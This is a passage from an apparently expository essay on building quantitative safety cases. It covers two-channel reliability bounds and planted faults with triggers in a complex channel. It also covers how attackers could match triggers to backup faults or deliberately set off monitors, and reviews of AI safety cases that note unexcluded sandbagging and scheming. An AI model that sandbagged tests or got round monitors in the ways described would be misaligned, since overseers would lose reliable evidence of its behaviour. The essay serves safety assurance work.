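*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI generally have to be conditional rather than absolute. But a condition can hide a weak claim, because any software is safe on the condition that it has no dangerous faults. The limit on π prevents this abuse. With a π of 30%, for example, 99.9% conditional confidence supports only about 70% unconditional confidence.

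### A complex channel with a simple one behind it

A conditional claim discloses the risk from a planted fault but does not reduce it. A second, simpler system that can take over when the first one fails may reduce that risk considerably.

Littlewood and Rushby analysed such pairs of channels because Sizewell B had been hard to assess. The reactor's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor.

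If two complex channels each have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, an assessor could not multiply the figures to get 1 in a million for the pair. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one channel suggests a hard demand, on which the other is also more likely to fail. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, does not consider it credible that the channels fail independently, even if they run software from different vendors.

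Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. Let A be the complex channel, which fails on a random demand with probability pA. Let B be the simple channel, which has a fault with probability pB. For now, both numbers are known. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it has a fault. To be conservative, assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is faulty.
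3. Whether B is faulty is a fact about B as a whole, not about the demand that happens to arrive. Learning that B is faulty therefore does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, which is still pA.

The probability of a system failure is therefore at most

pA × pB.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Supporting this bound does not require showing how rarely a faulty B would fail.

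### When doubts about the channels are connected

An assessor knows neither pA nor pB, and beliefs about them may be connected. Suppose the engineers were equally likely to have understood the safety requirements well or poorly. If they understood them well, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 0.1%. If they understood them poorly, pA is 19 in 10,000 and pB is 1.9%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, but the average of the product is 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice the product of the averages.

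Littlewood and Rushby argue that such connections come only from something the channels share, such as the requirements or a common mechanism. They therefore set aside a probability C for shared faults and assume that, if there are any, the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values when there is no shared fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the same channels as before, this gives about 2 in 100,000. They think the chance of a genuine shared fault could plausibly be as low as one in ten million, but choose the higher figure to absorb any remaining connection between the beliefs. It matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. Even if both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, the bound would stay at about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

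Another method needs no assumption about how the beliefs are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is below 1 in 10,000, can multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts (5% and 10%). The result is 85% confidence that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

### A planted fault in the complex channel

The published analysis concerns accidental faults, but the same reasoning extends to a planted fault in A. The bound stays the same on ordinary demands. On a demand that contains the trigger, A is certain to fail and only B can provide protection. pA is then 1, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to pB, or 1 in 100.

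A reactor with the same pA and pB will face 60 demands in 30 years. Without a planted fault, A has a 5.8% chance of failing at least once in that time. The system can fail only if B is also faulty, so the risk of system failure is at most 1% of 5.8%, or 0.058%.

If A has a 1% probability of containing a planted fault, and an attacker is certain to present the trigger during a real demand, the fault would add about one percentage point to the risk of a system with A as its only channel. With B as a backup, the fault adds only 1% of 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, and the total risk is about 0.07%.

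The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to be faulty when A contains a planted fault. That is hard to defend if one supplier worked on both channels. The risk from the planted fault is π multiplied by the chance that B is faulty given that A was tampered with:

| Chance that B is faulty if A has a planted fault | Risk of a system failure in 30 years, at most |
|---|---|
| 1% (no connection) | 0.07% |
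| 10% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.56% |
| 100% | 1.06% |

In the last row, B still protects against A's accidental failures but not against the attacker. The 1 in 100,000 that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for C is far too small to cover this case. The assumption in step 2 is also no longer especially pessimistic. An accidental fault in B would rarely affect exactly the demands on which A fails, but an attacker who knows of a fault in B can choose the trigger for A to match it.

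Separate suppliers do not help if both channels read the same sensor, because both can then act on the same false reading. An attacker may not need a fault in B if A can block B's output. Littlewood and Rushby describe an accidental version of this on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One main computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, but the system still treated that computer as healthy and so ignored the alarm.

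The assumption in step 2 is safe for predictions from a record without failures, but it can become optimistic once a channel fails. Popov found that if A fails in a test and B does not, the conservative assumptions can lead to the conclusion that the whole system is perfect. Under step 2, a faulty B would have failed along with A, so B's success on that one demand is taken as proof that B has no fault. B might still fail on other demands, including one with a trigger that the test did not contain.

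### A monitor for the car

A simple monitor can watch a car's driving function and intervene when it detects danger, although the car cannot simply shut down as a reactor can. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar product for this arrangement. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the driving function's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is faulty, plus an allowance for mechanisms that the monitor and driving function share.

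The monitor helps only if it checks a property that the error violates. Suppose it keeps the car below a set speed. When the sticker makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, the car drives through the junction at a permitted speed, and even a fault-free monitor would not intervene. A monitor that checked the car's position against a stored map of stop signs could catch the error, if the map was correct and came from a different source.

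Monitors can also intervene when they should not. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 classified the violent rolling of a stalled aircraft as faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that systems designed to stop when something seems wrong are easy targets for attackers who only want to disrupt them. An attacker who cannot make the cars crash might still halt a whole fleet by setting off its monitors.

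### Malicious causes in a safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A limit on π naturally belongs in the safety case, but engineers have historically treated safety and security separately. Netkachova and Bloomfield consider a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out security. They reject the common defence that an "air gap" isolates a system from the outside world, because often no such gap exists.

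They list several parts of a safety case that need more scrutiny once an attacker is possible. One is supply-chain integrity, which for the car includes the training images and the contractor that trained the network. Another is the independence of safety barriers, which the two-channel calculation relies on. They also warn that security controls weaken as attackers become more capable, so a limit on π may need an expiry date even if the software never changes.

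Evidence about the supply chain is much easier to collect during development than afterwards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most advanced AI models for relying too heavily on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one of many steps. This criticism applies especially to planted faults, because records of who supplied and altered the training data may be more informative than another million test miles.

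Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the developer of a safety case to build a logically sound argument, then search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt it. Doubts that survive are acceptable only if someone has assessed and accepted the remaining risk, and none may be both credible and able to change the decision.

This does not require π to be zero. In the car example, a π of 1% can be an acceptable residual risk for a 95% claim but is too high for a 99% one. An assessor who gives no limit on π cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable for the claim being made, so the case does not meet the standard.

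### How AI safety cases handle confidence now

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify an argument of this kind. They took a small part of a hypothetical safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which claimed that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting down the system within one.

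The argument had seven components, including the assumptions that connect the evidence to these steps. Barrett and colleagues combined them in two ways, multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts. With illustrative confidences, including only 60% for the evidence that detection would be fast enough, multiplying gave an overall confidence of 20% and adding the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% overall by either method required about 99.3% confidence in every component. They thought this would be extremely difficult, even for such a small part of a safety case.

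The claim about the car uses the same arithmetic, with only two components. If the seven-day argument also depended on the absence of a planted fault, and π were 1%, confidence in it would fall from 95% to about 94%.

Barrett and colleagues also found that new kinds of attack make residual risk hard to assess. Assurance 2.0 requires judging how likely and severe the remaining harm would be, which nobody can do convincingly for an attack that nobody has imagined yet. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack. For a car fleet, this might mean being able to switch every vehicle to a simpler driving mode within minutes.

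A later review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They considered giving numerical weights to the evidence but reported none, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A precise calculation also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

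The reviewers rated the evidence using five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in deployment. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. When sandbagging or a silent planted fault is possible, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards.

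The review could not assess overall confidence or residual risk because some defeaters were unresolved. A follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about an example safety case called RobotCorp. The case was still too immature for either to be assessed, and developers had yet to gather some of the evidence.

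### One number for the whole argument

An overall number can show which doubt matters most and when further work is no longer worthwhile. Without numbers, the developer of the car could not tell whether π already rules out the claim, and might pay for hundreds of millions of miles of driving that could not support it. Assessors who give even rough figures have to state how much they doubt each part.

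Quantifying confidence in an assurance case may also be a manageable amount of work. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that it takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. But the estimate rests on an assumed average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which was not measured, and judging whether a contractor might have tampered with a network could take weeks.

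In interviews that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety-case practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Many doubted that a single value could represent complicated evidence. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods and found that some could give implausible results and that their proponents had rarely tested them in experiments or against past cases.

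Multiplying confidences also gives more thorough arguments lower scores. If each component has a confidence of 99.3%, the overall confidence is 95% for an argument with seven components and about 50% for one with 100. A developer could raise the score by leaving out awkward claims, such as the claim that no fault was planted. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the overall figure as useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as a reliable absolute probability.

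*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to count resolved doubts. This avoids invented probabilities but has a worse defect, which is that it counts all doubts equally. A case that has resolved 49 of 50 doubts gets the same score whether the last one concerns a missing signature or a planted fault.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety case meant to establish a probability should include that probability as a claim, with its own supporting argument. The two-part claim about the car fits this advice. The road test supports the 95%, the inspections support the limit on π, and a reader can check how the two combine to give 94%. The case still depends on other judgements, such as whether the test roads represent real use. If nobody can defend a number for such a judgement, the developer should describe the weakness in words and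 state that the 94% assumes the weakness is absent.
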